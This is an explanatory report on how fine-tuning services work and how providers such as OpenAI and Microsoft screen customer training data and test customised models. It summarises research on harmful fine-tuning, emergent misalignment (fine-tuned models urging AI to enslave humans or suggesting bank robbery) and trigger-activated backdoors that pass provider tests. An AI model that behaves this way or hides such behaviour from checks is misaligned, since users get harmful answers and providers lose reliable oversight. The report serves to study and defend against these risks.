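# Fine-tuning as a service: how AI providers guard against harmful customer training data

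## How fine-tuning services work and what the provider can see

Fine-tuning means training an existing AI model further on a smaller set of examples. It changes the model's weights, the millions or billions of numbers that determine how the model responds. Several AI and cloud companies sell it as a service. A business that wants a language model to sort its support tickets, or to write in the style of its reports, sends the company (the provider) a file of examples. The provider trains a model on the file and then runs the result for the business (the customer). *Antibody* (Nguyen, Le and colleagues, 2026) notes that the customer can adapt proprietary models this way without machine learning expertise or large computers.

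The provider normally starts with a model that has had safety training, which teaches it to refuse harmful requests and behave acceptably. Fine-tuning on the customer's data can weaken the effects of that training. Researchers call this harmful fine-tuning, whether it is accidental or deliberate. The provider has to guard against it while knowing rather little about the data, and sometimes little about how the customer later uses the model.

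### One job from start to finish

A fine-tuning job begins with a file of examples from the customer, each pairing a prompt with the response the customer wants. The sample file in Microsoft's *Customize a model with fine-tuning* trains a chatbot to give accurate but sarcastic answers. Each line contains an instruction that sets the character, a factual question, and a correct, sarcastic answer. OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning* guide sets a minimum of 10 examples and reports improvements with 50 to 100. Microsoft has the same minimum but recommends hundreds or thousands, and accepts files of up to 512 megabytes. A person could read the smallest of these files in a few minutes, while the largest would run to tens of millions of words.

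The customer uploads the file, and Microsoft automatically checks its format, encoding and size. The customer then picks a starting model, a training method and a few settings, such as the number of training passes through the file. The job may wait in a queue, and training takes minutes to hours. After each full pass, the service saves a usable copy of the model, called a checkpoint. OpenAI and Microsoft keep the last three.

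Fine-tuning produces a customised model with its own name. The customer's software sends it prompts through the provider's programming interface (API), just as it would with a standard model. Microsoft charges by the hour for hosting and removes a deployment that nobody has used for 15 days. The customised model runs on the provider's servers, so any harmful answer comes from the provider's own systems.

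### What the training changes

The usual method is supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to reproduce the customer's responses. A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each position it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Training measures how badly the model predicts a given response with a quantity called the loss:

$$\ell_\theta(x, y) = -\sum_{l=1}^{L} \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x, y_{<l})$$

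Here *x* is the prompt, *y* is the customer's response of *L* tokens, and *θ* is the model's weights. The term inside the logarithm is the probability the model assigns to the correct token *y<sub>l</sub>*, given the prompt and the response tokens before it. A token assigned a probability of 0.9 adds about 0.1 to the loss, while one assigned 0.01 adds about 4.6.

Training computes a gradient for each example, which is the direction and size of the change the example would make to the weights. It averages the gradients over a small batch, moves the weights a short step to reduce the loss, and repeats this with the next batch. Nguyen and colleagues locate the weakness in that averaging. Harmful examples are averaged in the same way as all the others, because nothing in the formula depends on what a response is about.

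Many services do not adjust all the weights. Microsoft uses low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small add-on called an adapter. For a large matrix of weights *W*, LoRA adds two thin matrices, *B* and *A*, and the model computes with *W* + *BA* instead of *W*. A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix contains about 16.8 million numbers, while its adapter at rank 16 (the width of the thin matrices) contains 131,072, or less than one percent as many. Google Cloud offers adapters as the cheaper and faster alternative to full fine-tuning, which updates every weight and suits highly complex tasks. Even a small adapter can weaken safety training, because the customised model answers with the sum of the original weights and the adapter.

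In reinforcement fine-tuning, the customer supplies prompts and a scoring rule instead of example answers. The model generates several answers to each prompt, and training favours those that score well. To know what the model is being trained to do, the provider has to examine the scoring rule, which on Google Cloud's service can be the customer's own program.

### Who sells fine-tuning in late 2026

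Some of the models on sale are closed, which means that their owner keeps the weights. Others are open-weight: anyone can download them.

Google offers fine-tuning on the newest closed models. According to Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes*, supervised fine-tuning became generally available for Gemini 3.8 Flash on 20 November 2026, a month after three smaller or older Gemini 3 models. The notes up to 23 November do not list it for Gemini 4, Google's current top family. In May 2026, Microsoft's list included OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models and o4-mini, with GPT-5 in private preview. In July 2026, customers of Amazon's Bedrock service could tune Amazon's own Nova models and only one Anthropic model, Claude 3 Haiku, released in March 2024, according to AWS's *Customize a model with fine-tuning in Amazon Bedrock*. Most closed models that customers can fine-tune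 are therefore not the strongest that exist. OpenAI, long the standard example in the research literature, is phasing out its fine-tuning service. Its remaining customers will lose the ability to start new jobs on 6 January 2027, according to OpenAI's *Deprecations* page.

The same cloud companies also fine-tune open-weight models. Google fine-tunes its Gemma 4 family (Google Cloud's *Supervised and distillation fine-tuning for open models*), and Microsoft and Bedrock fine-tune Meta's Llama. In March, AWS added 12 more models to SageMaker AI, including OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and several versions of the Chinese model Qwen (*Amazon SageMaker AI now supports serverless reinforcement fine-tuning for 12 additional models*, 2026).

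Few public figures show how much fine-tuning services are used. Microsoft wrote in February 2026 that hundreds of customers had run trillions of tokens through fine-tuned versions of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini.

Open-weight models also limit what a provider's checks can prevent. On 1 December 2026 Amazon (2026) released Ergo, a capable open-weight model, and advertised that customers could run it on their own hardware or customise it with their own data. Someone who trains such a model on their own hardware is not subject to any provider's checks. Checks on fine-tuning services protect closed models and keep the provider from hosting a harmful model, but they cannot stop a determined person from getting one.

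### Why safety training can be undone

Safety training adjusts the model's weights until it tends to refuse certain requests, rather than adding a separate filter in front of the model. Fine-tuning on a customer's data then acts on those same weights, either directly or through an adapter, so it can also change the model's tendency to refuse.

The provider could repeat the safety training after every job. *Harmful Fine-tuning Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) gives two reasons why providers usually do not. The collection of safety examples is large, so training on it again for each customer costs too much. Repeating the safety training may also worsen the model's performance on the customer's own task, which is what the customer paid to improve. Cheaper computing would ease only the first problem. The provider therefore relies on the assumption,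 stated explicitly in *SafeTuneBed* (Hossain, Vajpayee and Rambhatla, 2025), that the starting model will still refuse harmful requests after the customer's training.

Huang and colleagues gave Llama 2 7B, an open-weight model from 2023, safety training and then fine-tuned it to classify sentences by sentiment, mixing in increasing shares of harmful examples. The larger the share, the higher the model's loss on its original safety examples, meaning it became worse at predicting the refusals it had learned. Accuracy on the sentiment task hardly changed, so a customer who tested only that task would not have noticed the problem.

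### Three gaps in the provider's knowledge

The provider carries out safety training before it sees any customer's file, so it has to guess what data the model will face. It can collect its own harmful examples and use them to prepare the model. Researchers who test such defences generally require that these examples differ from those in the simulated customer's file because, as Huang and colleagues put it, a defence against data one already holds would be meaningless. This requirement still allows the two sets to resemble each other in topic and wording, whereas a real customer's file may resemble nothing in the provider's collection.

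Even after the file arrives, the provider may be barred from reading it. A hospital or law firm may want to train on records that confidentiality rules or its own contracts keep from outsiders. Cloud companies often promise something narrower, which concerns only where the data is kept. In *Customize a model with reinforcement fine-tuning in Amazon Bedrock*, AWS promises that the customer's data never leaves AWS's secure environment, and Microsoft's standard tier guarantees the region where training takes place. Neither commitment settles who may look at the data, or whether a program may scan it when a person may not.

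The last gap in what the provider can see arises once the model is in use. A provider that stores prompts and responses can review them later and find that a customised model has been helping with something harmful. OpenAI's Responses interface, for example, stores a model's responses for 30 days by default. Under zero data retention, the provider promises not to store a customer's prompts or the model's responses after processing them, so it cannot review them later. It may still know that requests took place, but perhaps little about what they contained. For example, a logging option that Google Cloud offers its customers records the model, region, number of tokens, delay and any error code for each request, but never the text. Requests for help with fraud could look much like requests for recipes in this log, though Google's own records may hold more.

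A customer who uploads a readable file and accepts the default storage leaves the provider with only the first of the three gaps. Customers with the most sensitive data tend to ask for the most privacy, so the provider may face all three gaps with them.

### Malicious, careless and blameless customers

A malicious customer wants to remove the model's safety training. The obvious motive is to get help with things the starting model refuses. Huang and colleagues describe a stranger motive, in which the customer tries to frame the provider by uploading harmful data, drawing harmful answers from the customised model, and leaving the provider liable for what its servers sent. In both cases, the customer has a reason to disguise the training file.

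Careless customers submit harmful data without meaning to. A company that trains a model on years of unfiltered customer chats may include abuse or dangerous advice, and may lack the means to filter it out. Huang and colleagues consider this case more common than the malicious one, which is plausible, though they give no count.

Some customers submit files that contain nothing harmful, yet their customised models refuse less than the starting model did. Experiments have produced this effect with ordinary training data. Safety-degrading examples, which look harmless but make the model more likely to answer harmful requests, may be partly responsible. It would be unfair to blame these customers, and reading their files would not help much because there is no harmful text to find. A malicious customer can exploit the same effect on purpose, so the provider cannot tell from an innocent-looking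 file whether the customer meant harm.

### Measuring harm and detection

The basic measure of damage is the harmful-answer rate, the share of harmful test requests that a model answers instead of refusing. Many papers call it the attack success rate, even when there was no attack. Suppose testers send the same 200 harmful requests to a model before and after fine-tuning. If it answers 4 before and 90 after, the rate has risen from 2% to 45%.

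The measured rate of harmful answers depends on how a study counts them. Hossain and colleagues count every reply without a refusal keyword as a success for the attacker, even if the reply is rambling and useless. They also report a separate harmfulness score, in which a second model grades replies from 1 to 5. Test conditions vary as well. Of 24 recent defences they examined, more than 60% had been tested on a combination of datasets that was used for no other method. A before-and-after comparison within one study is therefore much more informative than a comparison of rates between studies. A defence also has to leave performance on the customer's task about as good as it would be without the defence, since a model that refuses everything has a harmful-answer rate of zero but is useless to customers.

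Two further measures describe how well a check sorts harmful fine-tuning jobs from legitimate ones. The detection rate is the share of harmful jobs that the check flags, and the false positive rate is the share of legitimate jobs that it flags. For example, if a hypothetical provider has 10,000 legitimate jobs and 20 harmful ones, a check with a detection rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 2% flags 18 harmful jobs, misses 2, and flags 200 legitimate ones. Only about one in twelve of the 218 flagged jobs is harmful, and if the reviewer isn't allowed to see the customers' data, they may have no way to tell which.

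## Two experiments in which customer data weakened a safe model

In 2023, OpenAI began letting customers fine-tune GPT-3.5 Turbo, the model behind the free version of ChatGPT. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (Qi, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) showed that a customer could remove most of the model's safety training with ten examples. *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026) found that newer models trained to write insecure code also gave harmful answers about subjects unrelated to code.

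### Ten examples for less than 20 cents

Qi and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's service, the only way they could access it, and ran the training themselves for Llama-2-7b-Chat, an open-weight model from Meta. They trained each model on 10, 50 or 100 harmful examples, with five passes through the file. Then they sent the fine-tuned models 330 other harmful requests, 30 for each of 11 kinds of use that Meta's and OpenAI's policies prohibited. GPT-4 graded every reply from 1 to 5, and only a 5 counted towards the harmful-answer rate.

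The table shows that rate before and after fine-tuning. The last two rows are for ordinary instruction datasets, which the researchers trained on for one pass.

| Training data | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama-2-7b-Chat |
|---|---|---|
| 10 harmful examples | 1.8% → 88.8% | 0.3% → 50.0% |
| 100 harmful examples | 1.8% → 91.8% | 0.3% → 80.0% |
| Alpaca | 5.5% → 31.8% | 0.3% → 16.1% |
| Dolly | 4.5% → 23.9% | 0.6% → 12.1% |

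The ten-example job on OpenAI's service cost less than $0.20. On Llama, it took five weight updates, whereas the original safety training used thousands or millions of examples. The test requests did not overlap with the training examples, so the models had lost a general tendency to refuse rather than just memorised ten bad answers. Qi and colleagues inferred that the safety training of the time changed models only superficially.

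A provider therefore cannot judge how dangerous a job is by its size. The harmful file contained only ten examples, the fewest that OpenAI accepts. But all ten were harmful, so the result does not show that ten harmful examples among ten thousand good ones would do the same damage. Later experiments with mixed data suggest that the proportion matters.

Training text that looked harmless also weakened the models. Qi and colleagues wrote a second set of ten examples with no explicitly harmful content, and none of the moderation tools they tried flagged it. The number of passes through the data, which the customer chooses, made a large difference. GPT-3.5 Turbo answered 7.3% of the harmful requests after three passes and 87.3% after ten. Llama answered 72.1% after five. The researchers reported their results to OpenAI before publication and noted that none of their attacks had triggered the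 company's checks on training data.

### Ordinary data, then and now

Alpaca and Dolly are public collections of everyday instructions with helpful answers. A customer would have no reason to expect trouble from training on either, yet after one pass through Alpaca, GPT-3.5 Turbo answered almost a third of the harmful requests. (The starting rates in the table differ because each dataset comes with its own standing instruction to the model.) Training on a dataset of questions about images similarly weakened Llama's safety. The decline varied by category, and malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning were consistently among the weaker ones. Larger training steps and smaller batches generally made it worse. Qi and colleagues suspected that the models were forgetting their safety training, or that training them to be helpful made them less likely to refuse.

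These results are from 2023 models. The finding about harmful data has since held for a stronger model, GPT-4. In 2024, researchers removed its safeguards with 340 examples, according to *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025).

The evidence on ordinary data is more mixed. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) repeats the Dolly test on three newer open-weight models. After one pass, average harmfulness on a scale from 0 to 1 had risen substantially, to 0.30 for Llama 3.1 8B, 0.20 for Qwen2.5 14B and 0.22 for Qwen2.5 32B. Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) report a milder result in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*. They trained four small Llama 3 and Qwen3 models on five harmless datasets, including Alpaca and a set of school mathematics problems, and sent them 1,840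 unsafe requests after each of five passes. Harmfulness generally rose during the first two passes and then fell. By the end, the two largest models (8 billion weights each) were about as safe as they had been at the start. Only the smallest, with 1 billion weights, had become more harmful on average.

Timing may explain part of the disagreement, since both studies that found clear damage from Dolly measured it after a single pass. The automatic judge may also contribute. Models that Vishnubhotla and colleagues had trained on multiple-choice questions sometimes answered a harmful request with a single letter, and the judge labelled many of these useless replies unsafe. Researchers who rely on such a judge could therefore mistake a broken model for a dangerous one. This error is unlikely to explain the 2023 results, because Qi and colleagues found that their customised models still wrote fluent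 answers and performed well on harmless tasks.

An innocent fine-tuning job may or may not weaken the model, so a provider has to measure safety after each one. It should also test saved checkpoints, because a customer may use one from the stage when safety was lowest.

### Insecure code and harmful answers on other subjects

The customised models in Qi's experiments did harm of an expected kind, by complying with harmful requests. But Betley and colleagues found models that gave harmful responses nobody had asked for.

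Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 synthetic coding requests, each answered with code that had a security flaw and no comment pointing it out. The model then wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time on new coding tasks. The researchers also asked it open questions unrelated to coding, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. It sometimes replied that AI should enslave humans, praised Nazi ideology or gave illegal advice. Across eight selected questions, 20% of its answers were misaligned in this way, compared with none from the original GPT-4o. The rate was about 50% for the newer GPT-4.1, while the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o mini had lower rates than GPT-4o. The researchers call this spread of harmful behavior beyond coding "emergent misalignment".

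These rates depend a good deal on the choice of questions. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, points out that the same group measured only 6% on a broader set of 48 questions that it had fixed in advance. The "one answer in five" figure comes from a hand-picked test, though even 6% would be alarming in a product that thousands of people use.

Betley and colleagues ran three controls to find out which part of the data was responsible. They trained one group of models on secure code written for the same kind of request. For the second group, they kept the insecure code but changed the request so that the user explicitly asked for flawed code, for example to use in teaching. They trained the third group to comply with harmful requests, much like Qi's models. None of the three groups became misaligned in the same broad way. The teaching control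 is the most informative because it changed only the apparent purpose of the code. The researchers concluded that a model learns from the intent that the answers imply as well as from their content.

That conclusion may not hold for every model. Nadaf repeated the comparison on Qwen2.5 14B, a much smaller open-weight model. It gave misaligned answers in 1.8% to 5.2% of cases after training on plain insecure code and in 4.5% to 8.0% after training on the teaching version, so the teaching context did not protect this model. Small differences mean little at rates this low, but a provider would be unwise to treat a stated educational purpose as evidence that a file is safe.

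The models trained on insecure code usually still refused explicit harmful requests, so a provider that measured only the harmful-answer rate might well have passed them. They also gave more misaligned answers when the question resembled their training data in form. Asking for a reply formatted as Python code made misaligned answers more common, and exposed misalignment in some models that had seemed fine when asked in plain English. A fixed list of ordinary questions could therefore miss the problem in a customised model whose users mostly ask for code.

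In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) trained GPT-4o on incorrect advice in eight fields, including health, law, car maintenance and mathematics, with 6,000 questions in each. Every set produced broad misalignment, and more of it than insecure code did. One model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank to a user who needed money quickly. Subtly wrong advice caused slightly more misalignment than absurd advice, which is a problem for providers because a reviewer is less likely to notice it. The effect also appeared in reinforcement fine-tuning when the scoring rule rewarded wrong answers.

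The subject of a customer's file therefore does not predict where the harm will appear. A provider that scans for violence or hate will find neither in a file of mistaken repair tips. To catch such a file, the provider would have to judge whether the tips are correct, which takes expertise in the customer's field.

When Wang and colleagues mixed good and bad examples in a file of 6,000, misalignment appeared once 25% of the health advice was subtly wrong, while for code the figure was 75%. This offers some reassurance to careless customers, since a support archive with a few errors falls far below both figures. The origin of the text may also matter. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) found that human-written web documents did not reliably cause misalignment, even when they featured villains and domination, but synthetic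 question-and-answer pairs based on the same documents did. Most of the other experiments also used model-generated text. Customers who produce their training examples with another model may therefore run a greater risk than those who upload old correspondence, though nobody has established this for real customer files.

### Why a narrow lesson spreads

The best-known explanation involves personas. Wang and colleagues studied GPT-4o's activations, the numbers it computes internally while processing a text. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations into separate features, many of which respond to a recognisable kind of text. Among 2.1 million features, they looked for those that became more active after training on bad advice. The one with the strongest influence on misalignment, the "toxic persona" feature, normally responds to toxic speech by morally questionable characters,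 and several others respond to sarcasm. Strengthening the toxic persona feature in the original GPT-4o made it give misaligned answers, and weakening it in the misaligned models made them behave better.

From this, they proposed that a model learns to imitate many kinds of character from the text it first trains on, including nasty ones. On this account, when a customer's file is full of bad advice, the model can lower its loss by acting more like a character who would give such advice, and it picks up that character's other habits too. Vetter and colleagues traced similar features in four open-weight models to web documents about villains and harmful power, which fits the account.

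Nadaf tested whether such a structure exists before fine-tuning begins. He compared the activations of Qwen2.5 14B, before any fine-tuning, when an instruction described the speaker as reckless and when it described the same speaker as cautious, keeping the wording of the reply the same. The differences for four unrelated subjects largely overlapped. He then blocked this shared part of the activations throughout a fine-tuning run. Without the block, the run led to 27.7% misaligned answers; with it, the rate was zero. Blocking a random part of the same size had no effect. This is good causal evidence, but it comes from a single model. The block also prevented the model from learning the narrow behaviour in the training data, so a provider that used the method on a legitimate job might prevent the model from learning what the customer had paid to teach it.

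A related explanation comes from work by Soligo and colleagues, which found that models trained on different kinds of bad data shift their activations in much the same direction, towards general misalignment. *Follow the Gradient* (Reddy, Abbas and colleagues, 2026) summarises this work and also reports its own finding of a link, in the model's gradients, between insecure code and the later harmful answers. On this view, training more easily makes a model bad in general than bad only at medicine or only at finance, because the general solution has a lower loss and is more stable.

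Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, dispute both explanations. They measured how far each of 822 test questions lay from the training data in the starting model's activations, before any harmful fine-tuning. The customised model's answers tended to be more harmful when the question was closer to the training data. The correlation between distance and harmfulness averaged −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship. Models instructed to act evil showed no such pattern, so a wholesale change of character seems a poor description of what fine-tuning does. Changing the format while keeping the content the same, by recasting advice as code or insecure code as advice, reduced misalignment by about half on average.

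Li and colleagues also found that not every kind of harmful training data produces the shared direction. In one open-weight model, the directions for bad medical and bad financial advice were very similar (0.77, where 1 means identical), but those for bad medical advice and insecure code were unrelated (−0.04). Removing the insecure-code direction from the model trained on bad medical advice made it more misaligned.

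Their prediction from distance rests on the broadest evidence, although the AI judge that scored harmfulness agreed only moderately with human raters. It doesn't rule out personas altogether, because a tendency that exists before training could still show up mainly on questions close to the training data. The disagreement over code is harder to settle, because code was one of the four subjects on which Nadaf found an overlap. He studied a model that hadn't been fine-tuned, while Li and colleagues compared models after training, so the two results may concern different things.

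Sceptics doubt that there is one stable phenomenon to explain. According to *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), the effect is more brittle than earlier work implied and depends on superficial properties of the data, such as response length.

The dispute matters to providers because a single internal alarm could catch all emergent misalignment if one direction or feature were behind it. The toxic-persona feature looked promising as an alarm. It rose when as little as 5% of the data was bad, even though ordinary tests still found no misalignment. The results of Li and colleagues suggest that an alarm tuned on bad advice might miss bad code. They also point to another safeguard, which is to choose test questions close to the customer's data. This works only if the provider can at least run the data through the starting model.

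Repair may take little training once a provider notices the problem. Wang and colleagues took a GPT-4o model that had become misaligned after training on insecure code and trained it for 35 short steps on secure code, after which it gave almost no misaligned answers. Correct health advice worked nearly as well. *An Emergent Mirage* at first found the same rapid recovery, but much of it came from differences in response length. Once the researchers had evened these out, they could push models back and forth between good and bad behaviour. A repaired model may therefore need fresh tests after the customer's next fine-tuning job.

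In the extreme case, called subliminal learning, the training data shows no visible sign of the trait it transmits. In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on plain number sequences generated by a misaligned version of the same model. Although they had removed numbers with bad associations, about 10% of the new model's answers were misaligned. The trait passed only between models with the same or a closely matched base, so the main danger to a provider is data generated by its own models or close relatives of them.

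### Is a closed model with fine-tuning as risky as an open one?

Several members of Qi's team drew on the ten-example experiment in the debate about whether governments should restrict the release of open-weight models. In *Safety Risks from Customizing Foundation Models via Fine-tuning*, a Stanford University policy brief, Henderson, Qi and colleagues (2024) argued that a closed model with a fine-tuning interface has a risk profile similar to an open model's, so policymakers should worry less about the distinction and more about how people use the models.

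The experiment supports part of this. In 2023, removing the safety training of GPT-3.5 Turbo was as easy and cheap as removing Llama's, and fine-tuning on ten examples did more damage to the closed model. Lawmakers would have been wrong to assume that only the company could modify a closed model. But the risk depends at least as much on what someone can do with the model after removing its safety training, and that differs between the two cases.

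Someone who strips the safety training from an open-weight model can copy the altered model, run it unobserved for years and pass it on, and the company that released the original can't take it back. A customer who does the same through a fine-tuning service never receives the weights. Every file they upload and every answer they get passes through the provider's computers, so the provider has several chances to intervene.

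Before training, a provider can screen the file, turn away a customer, or choose not to offer its most capable models for fine-tuning. It also controls the training itself, so it can require safety examples to be mixed into the customer's data. When Qi and colleagues mixed 100 safety examples into a file of 100 harmful ones, GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmful-answer rate was 23.0% instead of 91.8%, a large improvement but still more than ten times the original 1.8%. With an open-weight model, the person doing the training decides whether to add safety examples.

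After training, the provider can test the customised model and refuse to deploy it. It can also filter answers before they reach the user and watch for signs of misuse. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, lists blocking safeguards and monitoring among the company's protections for its models in general.

Lastly, the provider can withdraw access to one customised model or to the whole service. OpenAI announced the end of its self-service fine-tuning on 7 May 2026, eight months before the final date for new jobs. Existing customised models will keep running until OpenAI retires their base models, according to a company email quoted in the forum thread *OpenAI’s self-serve fine-tuning availability*. Whatever OpenAI's motive, Meta has no comparable way to stop people fine-tuning Llama 2.

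The strongest reply to all this is that a provider's powers do little good if they don't work or the provider doesn't use them. OpenAI could have blocked the harmful files in 2023, but its checks let them through. Testing after training can also miss problems. Qi and colleagues produced a customised model that answered only 4.2% of harmful requests in a standard test, but 63.3% when the requests contained a secret phrase. Betley and colleagues produced models that were misaligned only when a trigger was present. A provider could test such a model, find nothing wrong and deploy it. Monitoring might still catch the misuse later, provided someone can look at the conversations.

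Henderson and colleagues anticipated part of the objection. They allowed that closed models might prove better suited to safeguards in future, but warned that this could harm privacy, for instance if companies automatically inspected all customer data. Privacy is central here because much of a closed provider's advantage depends on what it can see. If a customer keeps the training file secret and insists on zero data retention, the provider can't screen the data or review conversations later. It could still test the finished model, filter its answers as they are generated and switch it off, so closed models would keep an advantage over open ones, though a much smaller one.

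The comparison can also favour open models, because the harm a model can do once its safeguards are removed depends on how capable it is. If a company offers fine-tuning on a closed model that is well ahead of any open-weight model, and neglects its checks, a malicious customer could do more harm with it than with any open model. "Similar risk" would then understate the risk from the closed model.

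The brief's advice to customers is sounder than its comparison. Henderson and colleagues recommended that providers warn customers that safety training may not survive fine-tuning, and that companies share the tools needed to restore it. Their example was a school app whose developer relies on the original model's safety without knowing that customisation has weakened it. A warning would not stop a malicious customer, but this developer would know to test the app before pupils used it.

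## How OpenAI and Microsoft check customer data and customised models

OpenAI and Microsoft check a fine-tuning job twice. Before training, a moderation system scans the customer's file and can reject it. After training, the company tests the customised model and can refuse to deploy it. The file check takes little computing and stops a bad job before training begins. The model test happens after training has already used computing time, but it examines the model the provider would host. A provider would need this test even with an excellent file check, because data that is harmless line by line can still produce a harmful model.

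One customer posted the log of a GPT-4.1 mini job in the OpenAI forum thread *Fine-tuning job fails after 3 retries during moderation eval refusals_v3*. OpenAI validated the files in seven seconds, trained the model for 47 minutes, and then began testing it against OpenAI's usage policies. One test, whose name suggests that it measures refusals, ran into an internal error twice, and the job failed after a third attempt. The customer could not use the model, although nobody had found anything wrong with it. Several other customers reported the same error.

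### Scanning the file

When OpenAI began offering fine-tuning for GPT-3.5 Turbo in 2023, it screened training data with its Moderation API, a classifier that customers can also use for free, and with a second system that ran on GPT-4. OpenAI wanted them to preserve the original model's safety features, but the systems missed the harmful files that Qi and colleagues submitted.

OpenAI may have changed the system since then. According to its more recent error message, OpenAI may reject a file because it "contains too many examples that violate OpenAI's usage policies" or because it is meant to make the model produce prohibited answers. "Too many" implies a limit on the number or share of bad examples. The second reason concerns the purpose of the whole file, which a classifier can't judge by looking at one line at a time.

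Microsoft introduced both of its checks in May 2024, when it opened GPT-4 fine-tuning to the public. According to *Announcing Fine Tuning for GPT-4, AI Studio Support, and API improvements* (AliciaFrame, 2024), Microsoft added them because customers worried about accidentally removing the model's safeguards and because it wanted to stop bad actors from adapting powerful models for malicious purposes.

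Microsoft's file check covers four categories of harm: violence, sexual content, self-harm, and hate and fairness. According to Microsoft's *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)*, the job fails if the system detects harmful content above a set level of severity, and the customer receives a message naming the categories. Read literally, this rule could fail a job over one extremely violent line in a file of ten thousand. OpenAI's check perhaps would not, because its message refers to the number of harmful examples.

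The file check can reveal less in reinforcement fine-tuning, where a scoring rule replaces example answers. According to Microsoft's *Reinforcement fine-tuning*, customers can write scoring rules as Python programs of up to 256 kilobytes. In a private preview, they can also run the scoring program on their own server, in which case Microsoft receives the scores but not necessarily the rule behind them. Microsoft could still look at which answers earn high scores during training, but a scan of the uploaded file would reveal little about what the model will learn.

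### OpenAI's 13 categories

OpenAI assesses the finished model in 13 categories, which fall roughly into five groups:

| Group | OpenAI's categories | What they cover |
|---|---|---|
| Hate and harassment | hate; hate/threatening; harassment/threatening | Hatred based on race, religion, gender and similar traits; harassment that includes violence or serious harm towards anyone |
| Violence and self-harm | violence; self-harm/instructions; self-harm/intent | Depictions of death or injury; encouragement of self-harm or advice on it; a speaker who expresses an intention to self-harm |
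| Sexual content | sexual; sexual/minors | Content meant to arouse, or that promotes sexual services; any sexual content that includes someone under 18 |
| Prohibited help | illicit; advice; propaganda | Instructions for illicit acts, such as shoplifting; other advice that breaks OpenAI's policies; support for ideologies that do so |
| Sensitive data | sensitive; highly-sensitive | Data that breaks OpenAI's policies, at two levels of sensitivity |

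The definitions for advice, propaganda and both kinds of sensitive data do little more than refer to OpenAI's policies. A customer whose model fails on "advice" has to work out from those policies what kind of advice might have caused the failure.

Each category has its own pass threshold. If the testers evaluate *n<sub>c</sub>* examples in category *c*, and *f<sub>c</sub>* of them fail, OpenAI blocks the model when

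$$\frac{f_c}{n_c} > t_c \quad \text{for at least one category } c$$

where *t<sub>c</sub>* is the highest share of failures that OpenAI tolerates in that category. A model that does well in twelve categories can therefore still fail because of the thirteenth. OpenAI's guide gives neither the thresholds nor the number of examples.

OpenAI then tells the customer in which categories the model fell short. The customer can see the results in the job record or retrieve them through the API, and use them to decide what to change before retraining. OpenAI recommends its Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave, as a source of ideas for additional training data. It also advises customers to run their own tests, because its categories do not cover everything that could matter in a particular product.

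The advice to add training data may be hard to follow. A contributor to the forum thread about the internal error warned that OpenAI's file check can reject a file for containing harmful requests, even if each one is paired with a refusal. Qi and colleagues found that examples of this kind reduced the damage from harmful data. If the contributor is right, the check may reject the file when a customer adds such examples to repair a model that failed the test.

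It is also unclear how well OpenAI's tests in the 13 categories would catch the models that Betley and colleagues trained on insecure code. Some of those models' answers would count as prohibited propaganda or illicit advice, but the models still refused most explicit harmful requests. The result would depend on which questions OpenAI asks and how many bad answers it tolerates.

### Microsoft's simulated conversations

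Microsoft tests the customised model by simulating a conversation with it, using the same approach as for its standard language models. It then measures how often the answers contain harm in the four categories used for the file check. If the rate is too high, Microsoft blocks deployment and tells the customer which categories were responsible. In its sample message, Microsoft lists violence and self-harm, and asks the customer to review the training data and resubmit the job.

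A uniform test lets Microsoft compare a customised model with the original. But it may miss harm that appears mainly on questions close to the customer's data, as in Betley's and Li's experiments. Microsoft could add questions based on the training file, which its system has already scanned.

Microsoft tells customers to use the same standing instruction with each prompt after deployment as they did in training, because the model might otherwise behave unexpectedly. A safety test that leaves out that instruction therefore examines the model under conditions its users may never encounter. The most informative test would include conversations both with and without it.

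Microsoft appears to prevent customers from using untested checkpoints. A customer can pause a job and use the model as it stands, but only after Microsoft has completed its safety evaluations of that version. OpenAI's guide describes a test of "the resulting model" but doesn't specify whether OpenAI also tests the earlier checkpoints that customers can use.

Microsoft describes its privacy terms in more detail than the test. It runs the evaluations in a private workspace for each customer, in the same geography as the customer's own resource. It does not store the training data in connection with the evaluations, and it keeps only the verdict, "deployable" or "not deployable". In a newer note on its OpenAI models, Microsoft also states that a customer's training data isn't available to Microsoft. Microsoft therefore has a program scan every file without letting its staff read the data.

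This arrangement would suit many customers with confidential records, although a hospital that may not let the data leave its own systems could not use it. The cost is that the verdict alone doesn't explain much. If a customer disputes a decision, support staff cannot look up the answer that caused it. They would have to run the test again, with the customer's help, and the new run might produce different answers. (Designs that hide the data even from the provider's programs would remove the file check altogether and leave the provider with only the model test.)

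Customers can't adjust the thresholds for either safety evaluation, but approved customers can change Microsoft's content filters, which work on a deployed model's inputs and outputs. Ayala (2025) reported in *RAI checks when training a fine-tuned model in Azure AI* that Microsoft's file check rejected violent examples that Ayala's organisation needed to train a classifier, even though the organisation had permission to modify the filters.

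### What customers complain about

OpenAI's and Microsoft's public support forums contain many complaints about the checks. Each is one person's account, usually without the training data, so outsiders can't tell whether the company made a mistake. But the posts include details of how the checks work in practice that the official descriptions leave out.

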